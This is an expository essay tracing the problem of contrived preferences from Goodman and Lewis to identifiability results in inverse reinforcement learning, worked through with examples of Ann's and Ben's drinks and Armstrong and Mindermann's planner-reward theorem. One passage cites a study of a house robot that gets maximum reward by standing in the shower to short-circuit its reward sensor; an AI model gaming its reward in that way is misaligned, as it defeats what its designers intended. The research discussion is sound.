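Goodman's "grue" raises this problem for scientific evidence. If a generalization gains support simply from its instances, the emeralds examined so far support both "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green", yet only the second is reasonable to believe. Goodman favored "green" because people have often used it to make predictions and have hardly ever used "grue", so on his account the difference between the two words comes from human habits.

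David Lewis wanted a difference that didn't depend on our habits. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he distinguished natural properties, which make the things that share them objectively similar, from unnatural ones. Naturalness comes in degrees. Having a unit of electric charge is perfectly natural, being green is much less so, and being grue is even less natural.

Lewis needed this distinction partly to compare the simplicity of theories. Without it, he argued, anyone can make a theory simple by inventing a word, F, that applies only to things in worlds where the theory is true. The theory then becomes "everything is F". Choosing a convenient programming language can lower measured complexity in the same way.

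Lewis also used naturalness to explain what makes it true that someone has a particular belief or desire. He had set out the problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), where he supposes that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including how each of his particles moves, but nothing about his mind. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine what Karl believes and wants, not how a real observer, who would know far less, could find out.

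One of Lewis's constraints, the Rationalization Principle, requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. If Karl's arm goes up, raising it should be the best option given what he believes and wants. Another, the Principle of Charity, requires us to interpret Karl as believing and wanting what he ought to. Lewis admits that "ought" here means ought in our opinion, and asks, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" Charity also allows for Karl's history, since misleading evidence may have given him false beliefs and his upbringing may have given him a taste for raw eel.

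Lewis proved in 1983, using a simplified model, that making sense of Karl's behavior is not enough to determine his beliefs and desires. In the model, an interpretation gives each possible world a probability and a value. It fits Karl if, whatever evidence he receives, he does what has the highest expected value. If Karl has the same evidence and acts in the same way in two worlds, we can swap their probabilities and values and the interpretation will fit just as well, because the swap doesn't change their total probability or average value.

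With made-up numbers, the swap might look like this:

| World | Sensible interpretation | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| People Karl never meets are well | probability 0.09, value 10 | probability 0.01, value −50 |
| People Karl never meets are in agony | probability 0.01, value −50 | probability 0.09, value 10 |
| Both worlds together | probability 0.10, average value 4 | probability 0.10, average value 4 |

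After the swap, Karl thinks the people he never meets are probably in agony, and he is pleased about it. None of his behavior would count against this interpretation. The previous section's examples contrived either an agent's goals or its beliefs, whereas here both are perverse, in ways that cancel out.

Lewis's solution was to make charity favor natural properties. We should interpret people as believing that emeralds are green, not grue. We should interpret them as wanting a long life, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks.

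Lewis treated a puzzle of Saul Kripke's about arithmetic in the same way. "Quaddition" gives the same answers as addition for small numbers, but always gives 5 if any of the numbers is above a certain limit. A student who has never added such large numbers might have been quadding all along. Lewis says that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", since it means doing one thing with small numbers or another with large ones. The student therefore intends to add unless there is some positive reason to think otherwise, such as a decision to start quadding tomorrow to tease philosophers.

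Lewis's proposal therefore allows someone to have a contrived preference, but only if something about the person favors that interpretation over a more natural one. The man who keeps choosing to suffer on Tuesdays provides such evidence.

Lewis's proposal also does more than assign unnatural preferences a low prior probability. An observer who thinks Ann is unlikely to have a calendar preference still allows that she might have one. On Lewis's view, if every physical fact about Ann fits a more natural preference equally well, she doesn't have the calendar preference, because naturalness is part of what makes something the content of a desire. In 1974 he had said that if someone proved that two very different interpretations satisfied every known constraint perfectly, this would only show that some constraints were missing.

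Naturalness helps us choose between some of the explanations of Ann's eight mornings. The sleep and calendar explanations fit her choices equally well, but sleeping badly is surely a more natural property of a night than coming just before the 3rd or the 7th. However, the explanation that she prefers tea and sometimes slips fits much worse than the sleep explanation. Lewis says we have to balance fit against naturalness, but he doesn't say how much weight to give each. It is also not obvious that naturalness counts against the explanation that Ann wants to do whatever she does, which mentions no dates and makes no exceptions. Excluding that explanation requires limits on what people can want.

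### Who decides what is natural?

Lewis later proposed such limits, which Elliott (2023) discusses in *Radical Misinterpretation* while defending Lewis's theory. In a 1994 paper, Lewis wrote that "gruesome gerrymanders are prima facie ineligible" to be what someone believes or wants. He also thought there were limits on what people find plausible before they have any evidence, and on what they can want for its own sake. For example, he considered a basic craving for a saucer of mud unintelligible. Mud is not especially unnatural, so this limit must come from something other than the objection to gerrymanders.

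According to Elliott, the limits on which facts a preference may depend on come from folk psychology, the largely unspoken understanding that people use to explain and predict one another. Elliott doesn't regard naturalness as an essential part of Lewis's view, and thinks these limits mainly serve to choose between interpretations that are otherwise equally good.

Other philosophers have given naturalness a larger role. On what Drobňák (2017) describes as the standard interpretation of Lewis, a possible meaning is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of fundamental properties. The trouble with applying this to preferences is that Ann's calendar preference would be almost as natural as a preference for tea. A definition of tea in the language of physics would be enormous, and adding "except on the 3rd and the 7th" would make it only slightly longer.

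In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson argues that naturalness matters to meaning only because it affects what it is rational to believe. He distinguishes properties natural for the purposes of metaphysics from properties we can rationally use to generalize from evidence. Colors, for example, matter little in the laws of physics, but we can easily generalize about them.

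The two kinds of naturalness also differ in the case of emeralds. In a world where all emeralds are green, everything, including the people and the trees, has the property of being in such a world. The same is true of a world where all emeralds are grue, so neither property makes things similar in any important way. Still, someone who has seen many green emeralds in many places has enough evidence to believe that all emeralds are green, but not that they are all grue. A standard of rational belief, rather than similarity, therefore excludes the perverse interpretation.

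Wolfgang Schwarz likewise rejects the standard interpretation. He points out that on Lewis's account, people's beliefs and expectations determine what their words mean, so naturalness is not needed to attach words to properties directly. Weatherson places his own position between the standard interpretation and Schwarz's.

Weatherson's example is about belief, but a similar argument about desire would lead back to Broome. If a standard of rational belief excludes grue, then a standard of what it is reasonable to want should exclude the calendar preference. Lewis would explain why that standard applies to what people do want, because interpreting people correctly already involves treating them as fairly reasonable. Broome's remedies lacked this premise.

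J. Robert G. Williams (2016) makes the dependence on such standards explicit in *Representational scepticism*, which presents what he calls the bubble puzzle. People's perceptions and actions directly connect their thoughts only to a small region around them. An interpreter can therefore rearrange what they think about everything outside that bubble, much as Lewis swapped the worlds.

Williams's solution is to require more than consistency. The correct interpretation is the one that makes a person most rational, which includes how well their beliefs and desires respond to reasons. A standard example in discussions of his theory involves Sally, who sees a tomato and eats it. A perverse interpreter could say that she thinks it is a chunk of mud and wants to eat mud. The belief and desire are consistent and explain what she does, but she has no good reason for either. To exclude this interpretation,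 Williams starts with the same physical facts as Lewis and adds facts about which beliefs and actions are justified.

Someone still has to say which reasons are good or which properties are natural. In 1983, Lewis thought that naturalness was an objective feature of the world, so nobody had to decide it. Shamik Dasgupta has challenged this idea with the example of a community that ranks properties differently, favoring ones related to the natural properties as grue is to green, and values theories stated in those terms. It is hard to say what mistake this community is making without assuming that our ranking is the right one.

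Philosophers still disagree about whether to keep the distinction between natural and unnatural properties. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes ways to reconstruct Lewis's theories, including his theory of reference, without perfectly natural properties. *Accept No Substitutes* (Sider 2025) argues against attempts to do this for Lewis's theory of the laws of nature. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* discusses an intermediate position, "parochial eligibility", which relies on a local standard instead of a universal one.

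Lewis's 1974 answer was also local, since he used our own opinions about what Karl ought to want. This is good enough for Ann, whose observers have similar lives and many of the same tastes. It would be less useful for someone whose desires we didn't understand, because we would need to know what was normal for that person before we could tell which interpretations were contrived.

In a 1983 postscript, Lewis wrote that he had also stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way", focusing too much on Karl alone. On his revised view, what a mental state means depends on what it typically does in others of Karl's kind. Karl might want to be famous even if the best explanation of his own behavior doesn't involve fame, because he is in the same internal state that typically makes other people seek it. An observer would therefore need to know about other people and about Karl's internal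 state, as well as his behavior.

The limits on reasonable desires may also vary from one kind of creature to another. Elliott thinks Lewis would have accepted that Martians might have different basic desires from ours. An observer who knew only about humans couldn't tell whether a craving for mud was an ordinary Martian appetite or the product of a perverse interpretation of the Martian's behavior.

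## Does watching the agent in more situations rule contrived rewards out?

An observer who can't say in advance which desires are normal for an agent could watch it in as many different situations as possible. Suppose the observer also knows how the world responds to each action and how the agent chooses, whether optimally or Boltzmann-rationally. Even then, some ambiguity about its rewards remains, and mistakes of an unknown kind would make the problem harder.

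### What experiments can settle

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behavior may not single out a reward function. Representational unidentifiability arises because rewards that differ only in scale or by a constant represent the same preferences, so no experiment could tell them apart. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions represent different preferences but make the same behavior optimal in every environment observed so far.

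In one of their examples, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. If the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, then y must be rewarding, and the distances show roughly how the two rewards compare.

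An experimenter who could set the transition probabilities at will could estimate the rewards of 64 states in 19 experiments. Amin and Singh find the agent's favorite state with a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between staying in one state and moving to another. One experiment can test many pairs at once, so finding the favorite takes six experiments, and finding the worst state takes six more. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, while the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Seven experiments, each halving the range of possible odds, place every state on a scale from worst to best to within 1 percent. Doubling the number of states would add only two experiments.

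The constant reward fits the agent's behavior in every situation, since it makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh classify this ambiguity as representational and set it aside. The constant reward is easier to exclude for a Boltzmann-rational agent, which would choose all its options equally often under that reward. The policy-copying reward doesn't arise in their analysis, because they let rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches. It is possible again in later work, where rewards can also depend on the action.

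### Ben's coffee

Ben sleeps badly after every coffee and well after every tea, and he knows it. He drinks coffee on a quarter of his mornings, regardless of how he slept. Suppose he is Boltzmann-rational and plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.9.

Perhaps he likes coffee more than tea by 0.7 and loses 2 whenever he wakes up tired. A coffee then gains him 0.7 today but loses him 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 through tomorrow's tiredness. The net loss of 1.1 is the gap that produces three teas for every coffee.

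But perhaps he dislikes coffee by 2.9 and enjoys waking up tired by 2. He then loses 2.9 today by drinking a coffee and gains 1.8 tomorrow, again a net loss of 1.1. This Ben has the opposite tastes to the other one but drinks exactly the same things.

The general method for constructing such alternatives is called potential shaping. A potential, Φ, gives a number to each state. The shaped reward is

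r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(next state)],

where E is the average over the states that may follow. The agent receives Φ(s) on arriving in a state and pays for the next state's potential, discounted, in advance. Along any path the additions are

Φ(s₀) − βΦ(s₁) + β[Φ(s₁) − βΦ(s₂)] + β²[Φ(s₂) − βΦ(s₃)] + …

and everything cancels except Φ(s₀), which the agent can no longer affect. Ben's second set of tastes comes from giving tired mornings a potential of 4 and rested mornings 0. He pays 3.6 with each coffee and gets 4 back the next morning, which was worth 3.6 the day before.

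Kang gives a short proof that shaping leaves a Boltzmann-rational policy unchanged. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run value of an action, and V(s) the value of being in a state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[V(next state)],  V(s) = ln Σₐ e^Q(s, a).

If shaping adds Φ(s) to the value of every action in state s, it also adds Φ(s) to V(s), because e^Φ(s) is a common factor in the sum. Substituting the shaped reward and the new V into the equation for Q gives

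r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(next state)] + β E[V(next state) + Φ(next state)] = Q(s, a) + Φ(s),

so the assumption was consistent, and the equations have only one solution. Every action in a state has gained the same amount, and since the agent's choice depends only on differences between actions, its policy stays the same.

For an agent in a single environment, this is also the only ambiguity. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that any two reward functions that produce the same choice probabilities differ by a potential. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the same result for the version of the model used in IRL. They also count how many numbers the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities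 in each state must sum to 1, so n numbers remain free. Ben has two states and two actions, so he has two free numbers. One is a harmless constant, and the other is how much he minds being tired.

### The logarithm of the policy

Rawat and Rust warn about one member of this family, the reward that equals the logarithm of each action's probability. Under this reward, coffee is worth ln(1/4) to Ben and tea ln(3/4), a gap of 1.1, and being tired makes no difference to him. For agents that choose at random, this reward is the counterpart of the policy-copying reward.

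van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that this reward always fits. Set r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) and suppose that every state has value 0. The value of each action is then just its reward, and V(s) = ln Σₐ π(a|s) = ln 1 = 0, as supposed. Choosing in proportion to e^ln π(a|s) reproduces π.

An algorithm can therefore search through reward functions and still only copy the behavior. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for a standard form of IRL, choosing among logarithmic rewards of this kind is equivalent to fitting a policy directly, for any amount of data.

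Van der Laan and colleagues show that the copied reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. It also predicts what the agent will do if someone takes options away. If Ben also drank hot chocolate and the shop ran out, all the rewards that fit his behavior would give the same prediction about his choice between tea and coffee. Removing options is therefore a poor way to find out which reward is right.

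Economists often choose one reward from the family by fixing the value of a particular action in every state. Kang describes this as a normalization that doesn't restrict what people may prefer. When people can turn down everything on offer, for instance, giving refusal a reward of 0 may be reasonable, as van der Laan and colleagues suggest. But the choice can matter a great deal. Setting the value of tea to 0 for Ben every morning, tired or not, would imply that he doesn't mind being tired, and so would select the reward that copies his policy.

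States that the agent never visits allow even more rewards to fit its behavior. If Ben can't reach a state, any reward there fits what he does. If an optimal agent could reach a state but stays away, an observer learns that the state isn't worth the trip, but not whether it is slightly bad or catastrophic. Boltzmann-rational agents eventually try everything within reach, so only the rewards in unreachable states stay hidden.

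### Changing the consequences

Now suppose Ben finds a coffee that tastes the same but doesn't affect his sleep. His choice no longer affects tomorrow, so only the immediate reward counts, and the three explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Coffee compared with tea | Waking tired compared with rested | Share of coffee before | Share of coffee after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes coffee, hates being tired | +0.7 | −2 | 25% | 67% |
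| Logarithm of his old policy | −1.1 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Dislikes coffee, enjoys being tired | −2.9 | +2 | 25% | 5% |

If Ben now drinks coffee on two mornings out of three, his taste for it must be worth about 0.7. We can then work out from his old habits how much he dislikes being tired, because 0.7 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.1. Watching him in only one of the two environments, for however long, would not have determined both values.

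Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. An agent's behavior in two environments with different transition probabilities or discount factors determines its reward function up to a constant, provided that the environments differ enough and the agent has the same reward in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains "different enough" in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward in both.

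Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. The 2n unknowns are the values of the n states in each of the two environments, and the two policies supply linear equations for them. These equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when their matrix has rank 2n − 1. For Ben's two coffees the rank is 3, as required. All 100 randomly generated cases they tried, with 18 states and five actions, also passed, as did a grid of 100 squares on which moves went astray with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other.

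Changing the agent's patience can distinguish between explanations as well as changing the world can. If Ben had a twin with the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5, the first explanation would predict coffee on 43 percent of the twin's mornings and the last on only 13 percent.

A deadline has a similar effect, because the future matters less as the deadline approaches. If nothing after Friday counted for Ben, he would drink coffee on Friday with probability 67 percent and on earlier days with probability 25 percent. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behavior before a deadline identifies the reward, but they assume that the reward doesn't depend on time. Without that assumption, a change in Ben's tastes on Friday could explain the same behavior. The theorem therefore excludes by assumption the kind of calendar preference that Ann's observer wanted to test.

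In practice, small differences between environments reveal very little. If the new coffee still spoiled 99 percent of Ben's nights, the first explanation would predict coffee on 25.3 percent of mornings and the last on 24.6 percent. It would take about 45 years of daily observation for that difference to reach two standard errors. The agent also has to know that the environment has changed. If nobody tells Ben about the new coffee, he will keep drinking it a quarter of the time, and an observer who thinks Ben knows will conclude that the copied reward was right.

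The agent's environment can also include other people. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower with unknown goals responds, as when rangers set patrols and a poacher reacts. If the rangers never vary their patrols, the poacher's behavior reveals only how attractive each option is on average against those patrols. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games even infinitely many such observations can't guarantee the leader a nearly optimal policy. The leader can do better by choosing policies partly to learn from the follower's responses. The leader's loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, so four times as many interactions roughly halve it, and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. They assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum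 of known features, so the leader has to learn only the weights.

### Facts the agent can't influence

Rolland and colleagues prove that watching the agent in any number of environments cannot fully identify the reward if the state includes a variable that changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state, such as the weather or the date.

This ambiguity is mostly harmless, even for someone who wants to exclude calendar preferences. Suppose Ann receives an extra point every Tuesday, whatever she does. She can't bring Tuesday forward, so the point never affects her choices. But if she prefers coffee to tea on Tuesdays, that preference changes what she drinks, and someone who watches her on enough Tuesdays will notice.

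In one of Rolland and colleagues' experiments, an agent moved around a grid while the wind pushed it in varying directions. They could not identify the reward, however many wind patterns they used. But after observing policies under four wind patterns, they could compute the optimal policy for any other pattern, because the remaining ambiguity about the reward didn't affect that policy. The ambiguity would matter if the agent learned to control the wind.

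The same is true of one form of potential shaping. Cao and colleagues point out that in the first version, which Ng and Russell published with Daishi Harada in 1999, the reward can depend on which state comes next. The reward would then subtract 3.6 only when Ben's next morning was a tired one, instead of whenever he drank coffee. With a coffee that let him sleep, nothing would be subtracted, so this reward makes the same predictions as the original reward in both environments. Under it, Ben can enjoy his tired mornings, but as long as his discount factor stays the same, the earlier deduction exactly offsets the pleasure.

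### A different reward for each environment

These results assume that the agent keeps the same reward function when its environment changes. Without that assumption, an observer can assign Ben one reward function for the old coffee and another for the new, each equal to the logarithm of the probabilities of his actions with that coffee. A pair built this way fits any behavior, but it can't be used to predict what he would do with a third kind of coffee.

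Assuming a common reward at least makes the theory falsifiable. Cao and colleagues prove that when two environments are different enough, a reward function that fits both policies is either unique up to a constant or doesn't exist. In Ben's case, the switch to harmless coffee should change his log odds of choosing coffee by the same amount on tired and rested mornings. If it doesn't, no single reward fits both periods, and the observer must give up either the model of how Ben chooses or the assumption that his reward stayed the same.

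It is sometimes wrong to insist on a common reward. Coffee that doesn't disturb sleep often tastes different, and Ben may dislike the taste. To use the theorems, someone has to decide whether the old coffee and the new coffee are the same outcome for him. Maurice raised the same problem when he counted staying home as two outcomes, depending on what he had turned down. Including the type of coffee in the state doesn't avoid the decision. It creates a single larger environment in which the logarithm of the policy fits again.

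The same thing happens with any fact that never changes in the record. If every observation of Ben comes from before 2027, his tastes might change in 2027. He hasn't yet visited any of that year's mornings, so any reward there fits the observations. Watching him for another year would test this preference but not a similar one about 2028. The theorems about unlimited data don't help here because they assume that the agent returns to each state repeatedly, which is impossible when the state includes the full date.

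### Tossing a coin for Ann's sleep

The simpler problem with Ann's eight mornings was that her two bad nights came just before the 3rd and the 7th, so nobody could tell whether she was responding to her sleep or to the date. Watching her on more mornings would probably separate the two by chance, but an experimenter can make sure they are separated.

Suppose that on each of the next 30 nights someone tosses a coin out of Ann's sight and wakes her several times if it lands heads. Her sleep then has no systematic connection with the date or with anything tied to it, such as paydays and birthdays. If she drinks coffee after exactly the bad nights, any calendar rule written down before the first toss, such as "coffee on the 3rd and the 7th", has a 1 in 2³⁰ chance, or about one in a billion, of matching her choices on all 30 days.

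The experimenter can randomize what Ann believes the date is, though not the date itself. She could spend the month in a windowless sleep laboratory where the calendar on the wall shows a random date each morning. If she asks for coffee whenever it shows the 3rd or the 7th, regardless of how she slept, she has a calendar preference, or at least a calendar habit. If the displayed date makes no difference, she isn't responding to the date. The machine that made Indy believe it was Wednesday similarly separated a day's name from what usually happens on that day.

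Randomizing one fact doesn't separate it from its own causes and effects. Heads and bad nights always occur together in this experiment, so a preference for coffee after heads fits Ann's choices as well as a preference for coffee after bad sleep. A preference about heads is odd to attribute to her because she never sees the coin, but that judgment is based on what she can know and care about rather than on what she drinks.

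The coin also doesn't rule out calendar preferences that someone writes down afterwards. There are 2³⁰ ways to assign tea or coffee to the 30 dates, and whatever Ann drinks, exactly one matches. After another 30 nights there are 2⁶⁰, and again exactly one matches. The matching assignment gets longer with every toss, while "tea unless she slept badly" stays the same length.

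## Does preferring the simplest explanation rule them out?

A simplicity prior gives the longer rule a lower probability. After 30 coin tosses, the calendar rule that matches Ann's choices takes about 30 bits to write down, one for each date. It has roughly a billionth of the prior weight of "tea unless she slept badly", and after 60 tosses roughly a billionth of a billionth. An observer who assumes that Ann always chooses what she wants can therefore dismiss long lists of exceptions.

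The policy-copying reward is harder to dismiss, because if a short rule describes what Ann does, a reward for following that rule is short too. People also make mistakes, so the observer has to infer both what Ann wants and how she chooses. The observer can explain any drink she picks by changing either assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that a preference for simple explanations can't separate what she wants from how she chooses, in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their paper on Occam's razor.

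### Planners and rewards

A planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents everything that connects what people want with what they do, including their foresight, habits and biases. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for each reward function, while a procrastinator's planner returns one that puts off the unpleasant parts. A planner p and a reward function R form a planner-reward pair, which is compatible with an observed policy π if

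p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows how the world works and knows the person's entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Any remaining ambiguity therefore can't come from a lack of data.

Suppose Ann drinks tea when she is rested and coffee when she is tired. Two planner-reward pairs could explain this. If tiredness makes her need caffeine, R ranks tea higher when she is rested and coffee higher when she is tired, and p always picks the higher-ranked drink. If tiredness leaves her too bleary to choose, R always ranks tea higher, and p picks the higher-ranked drink when she is rested but the nearest jar, which holds coffee, when she is tired.

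Both pairs are compatible with Ann's policy, and so are many others. Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. Their proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Ann's drinks are therefore compatible with loving tea, hating tea or not caring what she drinks. Conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward function. Behavior can rule out pairs of a planner and a reward function, but it can never rule out a reward function by itself.

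Watching the agent in more environments worked in the previous section because the observer already knew how the agent chose its actions. When the planner is unknown, varied environments may not help, because the planner in the proof can reproduce the person's behavior in all of them.

A short list of possible planners does help. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used the routes that simulated agents took among vegetarian cafés, donut stores and noodle shops to infer what the agents liked. They considered six planners, including some that were unsure which restaurants were open and some that let a nearby donut store divert them from a longer plan. Armstrong and Mindermann think the method worked well because the list was so restricted and, in particular, included no planner that aims for the worst outcome. Even so, some conclusions left two explanations open, such as that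 an agent either chose very randomly or failed to foresee its own temptations.

### How badly a helper could do

Suppose a friend has to serve Ann's drinks and knows her policy but not her reward function. The friend's regret is the difference in value, under Ann's true reward function, between the best drinks and the ones the friend serves. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved that in this kind of situation no policy can guarantee a regret of less than half the largest regret that any policy could incur.

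The proof pairs each reward function R with its opposite, −R. Write V(π, R) for the value of policy π under R, and V\*(R) for the value of the best policy. Reversing every reward reverses the total, so V(π, −R) = −V(π, R), and the regrets under R and −R add up to

[V\*(R) − V(π, R)] + [V\*(−R) + V(π, R)] = V\*(R) + V\*(−R).

The right-hand side does not depend on the policy. The best policy for −R is the worst one for R, so the right-hand side is the gap between the best and worst possible results under R. At least one of the two regrets must be half this gap or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound.

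Suppose the friend serves Ann on one rested morning and one tired morning, and each drink is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The total value of the two drinks ranges from −2 to 2, so the largest possible regret is 4. If the friend has a fixed menu, such as the drinks Ann would have chosen herself, some reward function makes both drinks wrong and the regret is 4. If one option is worth 1 and the other −1 each morning, tossing a coin gives an expected total of 0 and so a regret of 2, and no strategy can guarantee a lower regret than that.

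*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives another small example, in which an agent can move between two states but doesn't know which is rewarding. Alternating between them is the best it can do in the worst case, and this loses half of the attainable value.

Everitt and colleagues studied robots whose reward sensors might be wrong. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If any error is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. They didn't find this surprising, since a sensor that can fail in any way carries no information about the true reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, an unknown planner turns reward into behavior, much as the faulty sensor turns the true reward into the observed one.

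This bound concerns the worst case. It doesn't make it likely that Ann hates everything she drinks, and a friend with a suitable prior could ignore that possibility. Results like this are called "no free lunch" theorems, and they show that no method works well if anything could be true. The usual solution is to give simple possibilities more weight, which makes sense because orderly processes produce most of the data we meet. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal account of the result, Armstrong recalls initially thinking that Kolmogorov complexity might help here too.

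### Three degenerate pairs

A degenerate pair is one that someone can build mechanically from the policy, without learning anything about the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann build three. The indifferent planner returns the observed policy for every reward function. The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the anti-greedy planner takes the one with the lowest. For Ann, the pairs look like this:

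| Pair | Planner | Rewards when rested | Rewards when tired | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns Ann's policy for any reward | tea 0, coffee 0 | tea 0, coffee 0 | Ann wants nothing |
| Greedy | Takes the highest immediate reward | tea 1, coffee 0 | tea 0, coffee 1 | Ann always gets what she wants |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the lowest immediate reward | tea −1, coffee 0 | tea 0, coffee −1 | Ann always gets what she least wants |

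All three pairs have Ann choosing tea when she is rested and coffee when she is tired. The greedy pair contains the policy-copying reward, and the anti-greedy pair contains its negative. The greedy planner never looks ahead, but it can still produce these choices with the policy-copying reward.

Only the greedy pair combines a contrived utility function with a rational agent. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function but a contrived planner, which contains a complete record of what Ann does. Even a perfect test for gerrymandered utility functions would therefore give no reason to reject the indifferent pair.

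The pairs have very different implications for a friend who wants to help Ann. Under the indifferent pair, nothing matters to Ann, so the friend has no reason to help. Under the greedy pair, she is already as well off as she can be. Under the anti-greedy pair, the friend should take away each drink Ann reaches for and give her the other one.

### Simple in which language?

An observer who prefers simple pairs must first choose a programming language, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language. In *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) write K_A(x) for the complexity of an object x in a language A.

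A universal language can run programs written in any other. To construct one, number all the languages, and let the universal language U read a row of e zeros and a one, then run the rest of the program in language number e. Anything that has a short program in A then has one in U that is only e + 1 bits longer:

K_U(x) ≤ K_A(x) + e + 1.

This is the invariance theorem, which gives the constant that separates any two universal languages. Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the founders of the theory, remarked in 1965 that the estimates from "reasonable" languages should differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That is precise enough to discuss the complexity of *War and Peace*, but far too imprecise to compare explanations of Ann's mornings, because under a simplicity prior a difference of even 100 bits changes the relative weight of two hypotheses by a factor of about 10³⁰.

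The theorem is most useful for ever longer sequences. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that if we first fix two languages and then let a sequence grow, its complexities per symbol in the two languages converge. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the languages, the difference between its complexities "can be literally anything". The second case applies to someone explaining a particular person's behavior, because the behavior is already fixed when they choose a language.

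Müller illustrates this in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* with a million random bits, which almost certainly have no short program in an ordinary language. We can define a new language in which the program "0" prints those bits, and a "1" followed by any program from the old language runs that program as before. The new language is still universal. Each old program becomes one bit longer, but the complexity of the random sequence falls from about a million bits to one.

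The altered language looks unnatural, and Müller tried to define this unnaturalness mathematically. The altered language can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single "1", whereas the ordinary one needs about a million extra bits to imitate the altered one. Perhaps natural languages are the ones that others can easily imitate. After reading one random bit, a computer treats the rest of its input as some other computer would, so a stream of random bits produces a random walk from computer to computer. If the share of time the walk spent at each computer converged, that share would measure how natural the computer was.

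Müller proved that the walk over all universal computers doesn't settle down. It can continue forever along a chain of computers, each of which almost always leads to the next. The method works for some restricted sets of computers, but someone has to choose the set. Müller also argues that any attempt to remove the dependence on language will run into a more basic ambiguity, because one can always rename the things that bit strings describe. Ann's observer faced the same problem when a speaker described her tastes in terms of "teffee" and "coftea".

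*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) also calls the choice of a reference machine an outstanding problem. It suggests arguing about which way of encoding programs is natural, which is easier than arguing about machines.

### Why the degenerate pairs are simple

Armstrong and Mindermann don't need to say which language is best. They assume only that a reasonable language can express a few basic operations with short programs. These are applying a planner to a reward function to get a policy, turning a policy into the indifferent planner or the copying reward, completing the pair with the zero reward or the greedy planner, respectively, and negating both parts of a pair.

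Combining these operations can convert any compatible pair into each of the degenerate ones. For example, one can get the greedy pair by applying the original pair's planner to its reward function to recover Ann's policy, defining a reward of 1 for following that policy, and pairing this reward with the greedy planner. A language is c-reasonable if none of these conversions adds more than c bits to a pair's complexity.

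Proposition 7 states that in such a language, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. To prove it, take the simplest pair, (p, R), whatever it may be. Its shortest program, followed by the instructions for a conversion, is a program for the degenerate pair, so

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

The proof works because every compatible pair must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the degenerate pairs contain hardly anything else. It therefore doesn't require anyone to find the simplest pair.

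A few extra bits can still create a strong preference. In Python, the copying reward takes one line once the policy is available: `def R(s,a): return a==pi(s)`. This line has 27 characters, or 216 bits at eight bits per character. If the sensible pair were the simplest and the greedy pair were 216 bits longer, a simplicity prior would favor the sensible pair by a factor of 2²¹⁶, a 66-digit number. A more compact language would reduce the difference, but the proposition allows a large preference either way.

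A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, raised the related objection that its constant could be large, since it had to satisfy several conditions at once, and asked for an upper limit. The published version defines its constant more neatly but relies on intuition for how small c has to be.

Proposition 7 proves that some degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible, but not that the sensible pair is more complex than they are. The proposition would still be true if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, and Occam's razor would then select the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue separately that the sensible pair is more complex, but they state this as a conjecture.

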